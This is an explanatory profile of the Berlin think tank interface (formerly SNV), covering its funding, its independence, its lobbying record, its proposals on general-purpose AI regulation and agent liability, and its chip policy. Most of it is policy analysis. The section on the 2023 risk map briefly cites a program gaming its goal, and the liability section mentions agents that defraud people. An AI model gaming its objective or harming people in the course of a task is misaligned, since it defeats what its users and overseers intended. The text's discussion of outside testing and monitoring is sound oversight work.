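# interface (formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung), a Berlin think tank on AI and chip policy

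## What is interface, and who pays for it?

interface is a non-profit think tank with headquarters in Berlin that studies information technology and advises politicians and officials on it. Until 2024 its name was Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), roughly "foundation for new responsibility". Its five programmes, as interface lists them, cover cybersecurity, online platforms, AI governance, chips, and digital rights and surveillance. The papers range from introductory explainers to proposals for regulation and long-term government strategies, and all of them are free to read. In the summer of 2026 interface published, among other things, a study of intelligence services that buy commercial data, a brief on public computing power for Polish AI startups, and data on how German startups and industry compete for AI workers.

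Some terms come up throughout its work on AI. The AI Act is the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees the Act's rules for such models. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models.

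### From fellowship to technology think tank

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) started in 2008, during the financial crisis, with no particular focus on technology. SNV lists its founders as acatech (the German academy of engineering), the Federation of German Industries, the Union of German Academies of Sciences and Humanities, the German Sports Confederation and the executive search firm Egon Zehnder. They wanted young people from business, government, universities and civil society to work together for a year on a social problem. Companies such as Bosch and the energy supplier EnBW donated the money. The fellows' subjects included smart power grids, government foresight, urban industrial policy and European social policy.

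SNV's leadership changed at the end of 2014, and its purpose changed with it. Anna Wohlfarth, who had joined the board in 2012, took charge of turning SNV into a technology think tank, according to her Stiftung Neue Verantwortung profile, *Anna Wohlfarth*. Stefan Heumann and Ben Scott had already laid part of the groundwork by building a programme called the European Digital Agenda, which Heumann directed until March 2016, according to his Startupnight speaker profile, *Dr. Stefan Heumann*. The executive committee formally adopted the new direction in 2015. The argument for it, according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *About us*, was that Germany had good institutes for foreign, economic and environmental policy but nothing comparable for technology. A permanent staff replaced the yearly fellows. SNV had a budget of about €1.2 million in 2016 and employed 17 people at around that time.

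On 31 January 2024 Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (2024) announced that it would rename itself interface, and it made the change that June. It said that it wanted to work on Europe as a whole, because no country can deal with the problems technology raises alone, and that its growing foreign readership needed a name they could pronounce. By July 2025 it had new colleagues in Paris, Brussels and Vienna, according to its newsletter *Our Top Summer Picks and Latest Activities* (2025), and the Berlin team had moved into Publix, a building in the Neukölln district.

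### Legal form, leadership and method

The old name misled people about the legal form. Interface is, and SNV always was, a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*) with charitable status, not a foundation ("Stiftung") with an endowment. SNV explained that an association needs no capital and involves little legal expense, and that the founders chose the word "Stiftung" to stress that the work was non-profit. Because interface has no income from capital, it has to keep raising grants.

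interface is an association that belongs to its members, and it has very few. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, keeps a public register of organisations that try to influence it or the federal government. interface's entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), lists seven members in June 2026, four individuals and three organisations. Two years earlier there were nine. interface's website still lists the nine, including acatech, Egon Zehnder and the communications consultancy Deekeling Arndt.

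Wohlfarth is now the only member of the management board. Heumann, whom older descriptions list alongside her, left to run Agora Digitale Transformation, another digital policy think tank, from January 2023. Stiftung Mercator's *Stefan Heumann leitet künftig die neue Agora Digitale Transformation* (2022) announced the move. He has since joined interface's ten-member advisory board.

The working method dates from the fellowship years. SNV called it "collaborative problem solving". Staff spend a short sprint analysing a problem and sketching solutions, then repeatedly take the sketches to people who know the subject in companies, ministries, universities and campaign groups, so that they can drop bad ideas early. interface describes much the same method today. It assembles a network of people with the relevant skills, whatever their seniority, and tests proposals on them in workshops. Where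 basic facts are missing, an in-house technical team, the Data Science Unit, collects them. The finished work reaches politicians through papers, private briefings and parliamentary hearings. This method helps in fields where most of the practical knowledge sits inside companies. It also lets people from those companies comment on proposals before the public sees them, so it matters more who funds interface.

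### The money

The lobby register is the best source on interface's funding, because organisations must declare their figures there by year and in narrow bands. The campaign group LobbyControl notes in its *Jahresbericht 2023/24* that registrants can no longer refuse to disclose their finances under stricter rules that took effect in mid-2024. The 2024 column below comes from the April 2026 version of the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, and the 2025 column from the June version.

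| Declared by interface | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total donations | €1,370,001–1,380,000 | €1,610,001–1,620,000 |
| of which Stiftung Mercator | €580,001–590,000 | €890,001–900,000 |
| of which Carl Zeiss Stiftung | €180,001–190,000 | €260,001–270,000 |
| Grant from the Foreign Office | €150,001–160,000 | €260,001–270,000 |
| Grant from the federal culture commissioner | €190,001–200,000 | none declared |
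| Spending on advocacy | €30,001–40,000 | €30,001–40,000 |
| Staff time on advocacy (full-time posts) | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation in Essen, gave about 55 percent of all donations in 2025, up from a little over 40 percent the year before. It funds the Data Science Unit, general running costs, and work on technology and geopolitics, platform oversight, and AI. The Carl Zeiss Stiftung pays for research on whether Germany and Europe have enough skilled AI workers. The Foreign Office grant supports projects on international norms for state behaviour in cyberspace and on Chinese cyber operations, none of them on AI.

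The income lines in interface's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025* add up to about €2.37 million, and Mercator's share is roughly 38 percent of that total. The think tank spent €1.73 million on staff and ended the year with a surplus of €7,771.

American philanthropy has also paid for work on AI and chips. In March 2022 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of €390,528 (about $444,000) for "data-driven reports on AI-related talent flows and the global microchip supply chain", according to its *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung — AI Policy Analysis*. It filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, though neither subject is AI safety in the narrow sense. In 2024 the same funder gave €219,000 for the Data Science Unit, the chip programme and core costs.

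That last figure comes from interface's *Financial Transparency* web page, but the page's list of 2024 funders is hard to reconcile with the register. The list puts the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation first with €606,000 across two grants, followed by Luminate, another philanthropic funder, with €350,000. Mercator is listed at only €305,000. The register gives nearly twice as much for Mercator that year and does not name Hewlett or Luminate, although it has a heading for donors who give more than a tenth of the total. The page is also internally inconsistent, since its summary gives €1.35 million from foundations while the foundations in the list add up to about €1.99 million. The summary figure does match the register once €25,000 of company donations is added. The list therefore probably counts multi-year grants differently, but interface does not explain this, and the register is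 the safer guide to one funder's share in a given year.

### How independent is it?

interface makes two separate claims. One concerns companies: it generally takes no money from firms that its work directly affects, caps any single company's donation at five percent of the budget, and does not use company money for individual projects. The other concerns everybody who pays: funders have no influence over topics, methods, proposals or public positions.

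The first claim is mostly accurate. Business donations made up 20 percent of the budget in 2016, when the 14 company donors included IBM Germany, KPMG and Allianz, and the owner of SNV's offices on Potsdamer Platz donated the rent. By 2019 the share had fallen to 12 percent, according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Financial Transparency (2019)* (2021). In 2024 it was one percent. Two donations on the 2024 funder list still raise questions. HiSolutions, a security consultancy, gave €10,000 that was assigned to the cybersecurity programme, which does not fit the rule against company money for single projects. Siemens, which sells industrial software and almost certainly has a stake in European technology law, gave €25,000. But these are small sums in a budget of over €2 million, and they seem unlikely to have bought any influence.

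The second claim is too strong. A foundation that gives money for research on AI workers has influenced the choice of topic, even if it never reads a draft. interface's own list marks many grants as restricted or designated for a purpose, and a little under half of the money on the 2024 list was unrestricted. This is not evidence that a funder has altered a finding, and no such case has come to light. But the rules on company money do not address dependence on a foundation, and that dependence has grown. At the end of 2025 the association had about €875,000 in equity, enough for four or five months of spending. If Mercator withdrew, interface would have to cut programmes or find a replacement quickly.

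The personal ties are close as well. Wolfgang Rohe of Stiftung Mercator sits on the advisory board, as does Ben Scott, who helped prepare the turn to technology and is now with Luminate. Heumann left interface to run a think tank that Mercator founded. Two other advisory board members come from industry. Christian Bär is from DATEV, a software company for tax advisers, and Klaus Landefeld is from eco, the trade association of the German internet industry, whose members have a direct stake in platform and cybersecurity law. The advisory board does not formally run interface, since the association's members and managing board set its strategy, but it gives funders and industry access and a hearing.

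Government money raises a similar problem. The Foreign Office pays for interface's research on the UN's norms for cyberspace, and in March 2026 interface sent the ministry a paper on how the EU should use a new UN forum on that subject. Readers of the paper should know about the grant, even though a ministry may well pay for advice it does not want to hear.

Outside critics have mostly made the case in general terms. In *Die Finanzierer des Wahrheitskomplexes*, the blogger Norbert Häring attacks the funders of disinformation research and lists SNV among the organisations that the Hewlett Foundation funded to do it. This shows who funded SNV but is not evidence about what SNV then wrote. The campaign group The Good Lobby raises a more serious version of the worry. It argues in *What if US interest drives Brussels most influential think tanks* that dependence on big American donors can undermine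 the independence that gives think tanks their privileged access to EU institutions. Its main examples are Google, Microsoft, Meta and Bill Gates, none of whom appears among interface's 2024 funders, though several American foundations do. interface's answer to such doubts is its policy of editorial independence and a deliberately varied set of funders, which numbered 27 in 2024. But one foundation supplied over half of the donations in 2025, so the variety protects it less than that number suggests.

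### What the lobby register can and cannot show

The June 2026 entry covers the finances and lists nine legislative or policy matters on which interface tries to influence German politics, along with the papers it sent and who received them.

| Matter | Paper sent | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| German law to implement the EU's NIS-2 cybersecurity directive | 21 pages, October 2025 | Members of the Bundestag |
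| Revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act | 75 pages, March 2025 | Members of the Bundestag |
| New legal basis for the intelligence services | none listed | none listed |
| New UN forum on cybersecurity | 19 pages, March 2026 | Members of the Bundestag, Chancellery, foreign and interior ministries |
| Skills for technological autonomy and climate neutrality | 19 pages, February 2026 | Members of the Bundestag, labour and digital ministries |
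| Active cyber defence | 9 pages, March 2026 | Members and parliamentary groups of the Bundestag, justice and interior ministries |
| AI summaries in search engines | 18 pages, April 2026 | Members of the Bundestag, digital ministry |
| Special rules for AI computing clusters | 58 pages, May 2026 | Members of the Bundestag, Chancellery, digital, research, environment and economy ministries |
| Intelligence services' use of commercial data | 97 pages, May 2026 | Members of the Bundestag, Chancellery, interior ministry |

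Six of the nine matters concern cybersecurity or intelligence, interface's older strengths. The three on AI and skills are all from 2026, and the paper on computing clusters went to more ministries than any other. None of the nine concerns the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. This doesn't mean interface is inactive on them, because the register covers the Bundestag and the federal government, and the European Commission handles those rules.

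The advocacy figures also need careful reading. interface declares less than a third of one full-time post and at most €40,000 for advocacy, under two percent of its spending, although the whole organisation exists to inform political decisions. The figures depend on what interface counts as advocacy rather than research, and another organisation that wrote the same papers could count differently. The entry also doesn't include the number of meetings. In it, interface says that some talks start at the request of members of parliament or ministry staff and others on the initiative of its own staff, but not how often either happens.

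The entry records that a 58-page paper on computing clusters went to the Chancellery and four ministries on 5 May 2026. Most importantly, it does not record whether an official read the paper or changed a draft law because of it. Only the officials themselves or the later texts of the laws could show that.

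## What rules has it proposed for general-purpose AI?

SNV came to AI regulation through technical standards, which specify what a product must do so that a certifier can check whether it complies. In October 2020, while Brussels and Berlin were working on their first proposals for AI rules, *Vertrauenswürdige KI durch Standards?* (Beining 2020) examined whether standards and certificates could make AI trustworthy. Beining notes in her summary that companies drive most technical standardisation, which makes it an awkward place to settle what counts as fair. She returned to that question in 2021 with a guest article in the *Frankfurter Rundschau* on who decides what is fair and a piece on standards against discrimination and safety risks at work. Both appear in interface's *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications*.

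By 2023, SNV had turned to general-purpose AI models, which thousands of companies will build into different products. Unlike software for sorting job applications, such a model has no single known purpose for a certifier to test it against.

### The 2023 risk map

In July 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the final AI Act, *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) set out nine risks in three categories. Maham and Küspert drew their evidence from research papers, company documents and press reports, and ran no experiments.

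| Category | Risk | Example or scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Discrimination and stereotypes | Women made up 7% of the "doctors" an image model drew, against 39% of real US doctors |
| Unreliability | Misinformation and privacy violations | ChatGPT wrongly named an Australian mayor as guilty in a bribery scandal |
| Unreliability | Accidents | A factory robot fails to recognise a worker |
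| Misuse | Cyber crime | Criminals write more convincing phishing emails and fake bank websites |
| Misuse | Biosecurity threats | Knowledge useful for biological weapons becomes easier to get |
| Misuse | Political misuse | Governments or campaigners automate surveillance and disinformation |
| Systemic | Concentrated economic power and inequality | A few firms control access to models that everyone else builds on |
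| Systemic | Ideological homogenisation | ChatGPT's answers to a German voting quiz came closest to the Green party |
| Systemic | Disruption faster than society can adapt | Schools ban ChatGPT for fear of plagiarism |

The categories are based on the cause of the harm. Unreliability comes from the models, because developers cannot fully explain why a neural network gives a particular answer, and users can type in almost anything, so no test covers every input. Misuse would remain a problem even if a model did exactly what its user wanted. A reliable model used by well-meaning people could still shift income from workers to the owners of AI companies. Maham and Küspert use the term "systemic risk" only for this last kind of harm, which comes from concentrated development and rapid adoption. The AI Act uses the term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, so a biological attack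 would count as systemic under the Act but as misuse in Maham and Küspert's categories.

interface bases its case for regulating model developers on how companies build products from general-purpose AI models. A firm that wants a legal assistant rarely trains a model from scratch. It takes an existing one and perhaps trains it a little further on its own data. The product keeps most of the original model's internal structure, along with any bias or weakness from the original training. The firm often cannot see such a flaw, and it can do little to remove it without access to the training process. The same flaw can appear in every other product built on that model. One market map listed over 800 products built on general-purpose models in July 2023, up from 300 in January, while only a handful of companies made the models.

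Maham and Küspert concluded that the original developers may be the only people who can fix these flaws. They did not trust developers to do so voluntarily, because much of the harm would fall on other firms and the public. So they wanted binding duties in the AI Act, and pointed to the European Parliament's proposals that developers reduce foreseeable risks throughout development and involve independent experts in testing. Because a law on models does little for workers who lose their jobs, they also suggested education programmes, redistribution, industrial policy, money for safety research and international agreements.

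Maham and Küspert urge policymakers to prioritise, but their map does not estimate how likely or severe any of the nine risks is, so a minister with money to tackle two of them could not use it to choose. They also do not match the additional policies to particular risks or estimate what those policies would cost. The evidence is uneven too. Their case that developers embed political values in their models rests partly on two questions about rent caps that Maham put to ChatGPT and posted on Twitter. Their example of a system gaming its goal, a bug-fixing program called GenProg, is not a general-purpose model. The argument about inherited flaws, which was the part that mattered in the dispute that followed, does not depend on any of this.

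### The dispute over foundation models

By autumn 2023, negotiators were arguing about whether the Act should contain rules for models (many called them "foundation models") at all. Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states, had proposed three tiers of duties. All models would face some transparency rules, and "very capable" models, identified by the amount of compute used to train them, would face more. The third tier would cover systems with very many users.

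The European AI Forum, an industry association, objected on 24 October together with three companies, Lengoo, Nyonic and the German language-model developer Aleph Alpha. In their statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), they accepted tiers but rejected compute as the dividing line. They argued that training compute has no bearing on a model's risk, that lawmakers would have to keep updating the figure, and that developers could easily get around it. They proposed dividing models by openness instead. Developers who published their model and its risk documentation would have no further duties. Developers of closed models would have to submit to regular testing by outsiders vetted by the AI Office, and to independent audits after release. Interface first called for mandatory outside testing a year and a half later.

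Italy, France and Germany went much further on 18 November. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they opposed tiers and "un-tested norms" for foundation models. Developers would instead have to publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do, its limits and how the developer tested it. A code of conduct would govern the rest, with no sanctions at first. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change of course to pressure from the countries' own AI companies.

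The best argument in the three governments' paper is that the risk lies in how AI is used, not in the technology. The same model can write a birthday poem or reject a job applicant, and only the second use threatens anyone's rights. Rules on use make sense for harms of that kind. They work much less well when the firm that builds the product can't see or fix the flaw, and they don't cover a person who asks a model directly for help with a pathogen, because no regulated product is involved. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later compared the models to car engines, because regulators set safety standards for the engine and don't start afresh with every car that contains it.

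Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported at the time that Parliament wanted binding rules in the text of the law. Parliament largely got them. The final Act places documentation and copyright duties on providers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source models. It adds safety duties for models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute. The European AI Forum had rejected this kind of threshold. The three governments got a code as the main route to compliance, but it is backed by a law and fines.

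### The case for outside testing

The Act gives little detail on how a company should test a model or judge its risks. Thirteen independent experts therefore spent eleven months leading the drafting of a Code of Practice, with comments from more than 1,000 participants. Companies that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The most contentious question was whether to require outside testing of the most capable models before release.

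In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025), Lisa Soder of interface and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, another policy organisation, argued that providers of general-purpose AI models should have to get a third-party assessment unless a four-week search turns up no qualified assessor. The assessment would include an independent review of how the company manages risk and tests in which outsiders try to get harmful output from the model. Soder and Oueslati also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, and the EU and its member states to fund a market for assessors' services and build up public testing bodies.

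Their main argument is that companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. Testing a general-purpose model involves many choices of method, and a company can choose the ones that produce favourable results. EU law already requires outside checks on medical devices, some machines and the largest online platforms, so they ask why AI models should be exempt when syringes and boilers are not. They also cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as warnings against self-policing. Enron and Wirecard don't really fit, because both had outside auditors who approved their accounts for years. Those two scandals suggest that an assessor must also be independent of the client who pays, which makes accreditation more important to the proposal than the paper's emphasis implies.

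The economic argument is more original. A carmaker is big enough to demand safety certificates from its suppliers, but a startup that builds on a large American model must take the terms on offer, along with the legal risk. Soder and Oueslati argue that a public assessment of the underlying model would give small European firms the assurance they can't negotiate for themselves. This follows from SNV's 2023 point about inherited flaws. But Soder and Oueslati offer no data on how many firms hold back for lack of such assurance, or on what an assessment would cost.

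Industry bodies called external risk assessments in the Code's third draft "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May, a law firm. Companies could also cite the Act's preamble, which, as the technology news site The Decoder noted, lets providers use internal or external testing "as appropriate". There were few qualified assessors, and the science of testing was young. The four-week exemption is a sensible response to the shortage of assessors, but it doesn't address weak methods, which can give false comfort in external tests as well as internal ones.

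### What the final Code requires

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 July 2025, made outside testing the default for models with systemic risk, with two exemptions. A company can skip the testing if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable comparison model, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search.

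Suppose a company is about to release a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the threshold, and wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the March proposal, an outside assessor would test the model and review how the company manages risk. Under the Code, the company runs its own tests, and outside evaluators also test the model for this risk. If every qualified group is busy, both sets of rules let the company go ahead without one after about four weeks of searching, but the Code requires it to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

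If the company's next release is a modest update, the March proposal would require another outside assessment, but the Code may not if the company can show that the update is no more dangerous than a suitable earlier model. Companies update their models often, so this exemption could cover a large share of releases, and the company is the first to judge whether it applies.

The drafters therefore kept outside testing as the default, with an exemption for companies that search for an outside evaluator and fail to find one. They weakened the duty with the exemption for similarly safe models and limited it to tests of the model, without requiring a general outside review of the company's risk management. The Code describes what makes an evaluator qualified but doesn't set up an accreditation scheme. The human rights group WITNESS regretted the lack of a "more robust" duty of third-party evaluation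 but welcomed the outside audits and testing it found in the text.

None of this shows that interface caused the result. The Code's first draft already included independent testing before release, months before Soder and Oueslati wrote. They published on 20 March 2025, nine days after the third draft appeared and ten days before the comment deadline in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They were defending an existing clause against companies that wanted it removed. The match between four weeks and 20 business days is striking, but that is an obvious length for a public call, and hundreds of other participants also sent comments.

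### Two tiers and a small regulator

A week after the Code came out, *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explained how it works. The first tier covers all providers of general-purpose models. They fill in a standard form about each model, except most open-source ones, and adopt a copyright policy. Courts still decide whether a company complies with EU copyright law, even if it follows the Code's copyright chapter.

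The second tier applies to models with systemic risk. A provider must write down in advance what level of risk it would consider unacceptable, test the model at set points during development, and compare the results with that level before deciding whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop. It must also protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report on each model. Much of this resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised voluntarily, but the AI Office can demand information, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, have a model taken off the market.

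Soder and Prović doubted that the AI Office was ready to use these powers. It needed staff who could argue on equal terms with engineers at the richest technology companies, and political backing against pressure from the US government. They recommended that it hire experts directly from those companies, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done. They also wanted a regular schedule for updating the Code. They noted that the drafters had replaced earlier whistleblower provisions with a reference to existing EU law, which probably doesn't protect employees in the United States.

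They also doubted the compute threshold, calling it "a crude proxy". The drafters expected the second tier to cover 5 to 15 providers, but about 33 models already exceeded the threshold. This comparison overstates the problem because one provider can have several models. Still, it partly supports the European AI Forum's 2023 argument. Compute does roughly track capability, contrary to the Forum's claim, but a fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow.

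The paper discloses that Ema Prović was an officer at the AI Office when she co-wrote it, and that the Commission had the right to review it for accuracy and sensitive information. It is a reliable guide to the Code's contents and openly discusses the AI Office's lack of capacity, but it is not an independent assessment of the office.

They also said the rules would become enforceable in August 2025, which was a year too early. Companies have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. Under that timetable, as of December 2026 the AI Office has had its powers over new models for four months, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.

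### Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions for a user, such as booking travel or managing a warehouse, without constant supervision. If an agent buys the wrong goods or defrauds somebody, a court has to decide who pays. In April 2025, Soder, Julia Smakman, Connor Dunlop and Oliver Sussman addressed this problem in interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, written in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute.

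A person who sues for negligence normally has to show that harm occurred, that a particular party caused it, and that reasonable care would have prevented it. AI agents make each of these harder to show. Some harms, such as a lost job opportunity, are difficult to prove. Several companies may have supplied the model, the software around it and the final product. And an agent can act in ways that neither its developer nor its user foresaw.

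The four authors looked to Britain's laws on self-driving cars, which assign liability to whoever is in control. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and responsibility moves to the company behind the technology. Under a 2018 law on civil claims, an insurer compensates the victim quickly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

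They apply it to agents with a scale from 1 to 5. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and how freely it can use outside tools and websites. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. At level 5, it pursues open-ended goals with little human involvement, and the developer bears more. If a level 2 agent orders the wrong part from an approved supplier after its user has confirmed the order, the user pays for the mistake. If a level 5 agent chooses the supplier, negotiates and places the order unprompted, the developer should probably pay. The paper is inconsistent about where the shift begins. In its summary, responsibility moves towards developers from level 3, but in the main text, users remain in charge up to level 3 and liability moves away from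 them at level 4. This leaves liability unclear at level 3, where many useful agents will probably fall.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads under the new law, so nobody knew whether its rules worked. A regulator must approve such a car before it drives itself, but agents face no comparable check. There is also no accepted way to measure an agent's autonomy. If less control always meant less liability, users would have a reason to pick the most autonomous agent and stop paying attention. The paper therefore proposes that users keep a duty to choose and deploy agents carefully, which is reasonable but brings back some of the uncertainty that the scale was meant to remove. The more practical proposals, that developers log what agents do, label their actions and publish their limits, don't need the scale. Developers could adopt them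 now, and courts would then have evidence whatever liability rule they apply.

### Technical tools, and the people who left

Soder's other theme was that regulators lack the technical means to check whether companies obey the rules. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), led by Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall, surveys the missing tools, including ways to test models and verify what companies say about their training. Interface's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists the paper under Soder's name alone, but she was one of more than thirty authors, and it is unclear which parts she wrote. Reuel and three other co-authors, Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Nitarshan Rajkumar, later helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. Soder's short notice for interface, *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight*, announced a workshop at a machine-learning conference in Vancouver in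 July 2025. Researchers were to meet officials from the AI Office and its American, British and Canadian counterparts to discuss how to monitor models, audit them and halt dangerous activity.

Two of the people behind these proposals now work at the EU's AI Office. Sabrina Küspert joined it after working on the AI Act negotiations for the European Commission. Soder is a policy officer there and works on best practices for developers of the most advanced models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Soder*. Pegah Maham has also left interface.

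interface seems to have published little on the most capable models since. In July 2026 the articles, op-eds and position statements on its AI page, under *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications*, included nothing newer on them than Soder's workshop notice. The other recent entries were mostly about skilled workers and investment. The departures are a plausible reason, since Soder wrote or co-wrote all the 2025 papers on the subject.

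In April 2026, interface published its most recent proposal on a product built with general-purpose AI models, a paper on AI summaries in search engines. These summaries are generated answers that appear above or instead of the usual links. The paper addresses one use of general-purpose AI on online platforms, an older specialism of the think tank, and does not cover testing the models themselves.

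## What does it say about chips and computing power?

SNV's work on chips grew out of its work on network security. Jan-Peter Kleinhans joined in 2014 to study why companies sell so many insecure internet-connected devices, and from 2018 to 2020 he worked on whether governments could trust the makers of 5G equipment. According to interface's *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*, this work drew his attention to the strategic importance of chips, and he headed SNV's chip programme from 2020. The foreign ministries of Germany, Finland and Sweden, the Dutch economics ministry and Finland's emergency supply agency paid for the programme's first papers. Kleinhans has since left. According to interface, Julia Christina Hess, who co-wrote many of the later papers, now leads the programme.

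### How an AI chip gets made

The programme's first paper, Kleinhans and Baisakova's *The global semiconductor value chain* (2020), was an explainer. A chip goes through three steps. One company designs it, a factory (a "fab") makes it on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and a third firm cuts up the wafer, then tests and packages the chips. Design takes skilled engineers, a fab costs many billions of dollars, and packaging has traditionally relied on cheap labour. Companies therefore specialised, and the steps ended up in different countries.

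Nvidia, an American company that owns no fabs, designs AI chips such as the H100 with software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA, three US-based firms that together control the market for such software. Its engineers have to choose a fab early, because moving a finished design to another manufacturer, even to a process of the same generation, means starting almost from scratch. Nvidia had over 80 percent of the market for AI chips in data centres in 2020, according to Kleinhans's *Testimony before the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022).

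TSMC in Taiwan then makes the chip, in more than 1,000 process steps over about three months. TSMC had 53 percent of the world market for contract manufacturing in 2021 and, according to the market research firm TrendForce, about 70 percent in 2025. To print the finest patterns, it needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. It also needs American and Japanese machines for other steps, hundreds of chemicals, many of them from Japan, and wafers from a market where five firms hold 90 percent.

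The chip also needs very fast memory. As Nowicka explains in *From Chips to Grids* (2026), manufacturers mount stacks of it beside the processor in the same package, so that data travels only a short distance. In 2021, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron sold more than 94 percent of the broader class of memory that includes these stacks.

No country could do all of this alone without rebuilding several industries at once, and the suppliers' governments know it. From 2019 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company Huawei's chip design arm from American design software, and that same year Japan restricted exports of chemicals that South Korean chip factories depended on. Kleinhans and Baisakova concluded that a government should keep its place in some parts of the supply chain that other countries need, and maintain good trade relations to get the rest.

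### The case against a 2nm fab

In March 2021 the European Commission announced that it wanted Europe to have a fifth of the world chip market by 2030 and fabs for the most advanced chips, the "2nm" generation. The nanometre figures once described a physical size and are now marketing terms, but a smaller number still means a denser chip. Within weeks, Kleinhans (2021) replied in *The lack of semiconductor manufacturing in Europe* that such a fab would waste billions because it would have no customers.

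He used market researchers' data on fab capacity, equipment spending and orders. Europe could process 1.18 million wafers a month in 2020, under 6 percent of the world total, and about half of that capacity used processes more than twenty years old. Its capacity had grown by 18 percent in ten years, while China's had tripled. Europe's share of spending on chipmaking equipment had fallen from nearly 12 percent in 2003 to 3 percent.

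Kleinhans thought these numbers reflected a sensible response to demand, although the Commission could have used them to argue for a fab. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics sell mostly to carmakers and industry, which want sensors, power chips and controllers. Most of these gain little from smaller transistors. Nearly all the customers for the most advanced processes were American. European designs were only part of a catch-all category that was expected to take 6 percent of 7nm capacity and 8 percent of 5nm capacity in 2021. Europe's share of sales by companies that design chips but don't make them had halved in a decade, to 2 percent.

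A new fab cost close to $20 billion and had to run at almost full capacity to earn that back. American designers would have little reason to place orders in Europe once TSMC and Samsung had fabs in the United States. So Kleinhans wanted the EU to spend on chip design first and, if it insisted on fabs, to build them for processes of 14nm and above.

He also rejected the popular argument based on the car industry's chip shortage. Carmakers had stopped ordering chips in 2020, kept almost no stock, and found the fabs busy with orders for consumer electronics when they started ordering again. Most of the missing chips were made with old processes anyway.

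The argument about demand has held up well, even through the AI boom. European data centres now buy far more advanced chips than in 2021, but these are mostly American designs, and the designer chooses the fab. His answer on security has held up less well. He thought Europe could reduce the risk of relying on Taiwan by buying from fabs in the United States. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on AI chip exports that would have applied to Poland and several other EU members, and withdrew them only in May. Buying from American fabs helps if there is a war or an earthquake in Taiwan, but not if the US government restricts sales.

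### What happened to the fabs

The EU went ahead with subsidies. The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, was meant to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and raise Europe's share of chip production to 20 percent by 2030. Germany's biggest project was a pair of Intel fabs in Magdeburg. The plan grew from €17 billion to €30 billion, with 3,000 jobs, according to the business site MyBusinessFuture. The government promised about €10 billion of that. Intel cancelled the project in July 2025.

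TSMC's joint venture in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP is going ahead. It will make 12 to 28nm chips, roughly the range Kleinhans had recommended, though the blog seylaw (2026) criticises them as a decade behind the leading edge. Three of the fab's likely customers own part of it. The two projects fit his argument well, but they are not a clean test of it, because Intel was in financial trouble and was cutting back elsewhere too.

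In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors found that the EU was very unlikely to reach its 20 percent target. The Commission's own forecast for 2030 was 11.7 percent. The auditors also noted that the Commission controlled only about 5 percent of the expected funding, and the rest was to come from member states and companies. Nine months earlier, in *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions*, Kleinhans (2024) had called on the member states to drive the next steps.

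Security is the best reason to pay for fabs regardless of the market, because armies need chips in a crisis even if Taiwan's are cheaper. As the EU prepared to revise the Act, GLOBSEC US Foundation's *The Fab is Not Enough* (2026) proposed that Europe treat chips like ammunition, with defence ministries as the main customers for trusted fabs and a strategic stockpile. It called for a fund of €80–120 billion up to 2035 and one leading-edge complex that Europe would keep upgrading. SPRIND's *A Semiconductor Strategy for the European Union* (2021), from a working group at Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, made an industrial argument and called for pilot lines for advanced chips that would work closely with high-volume fabs.

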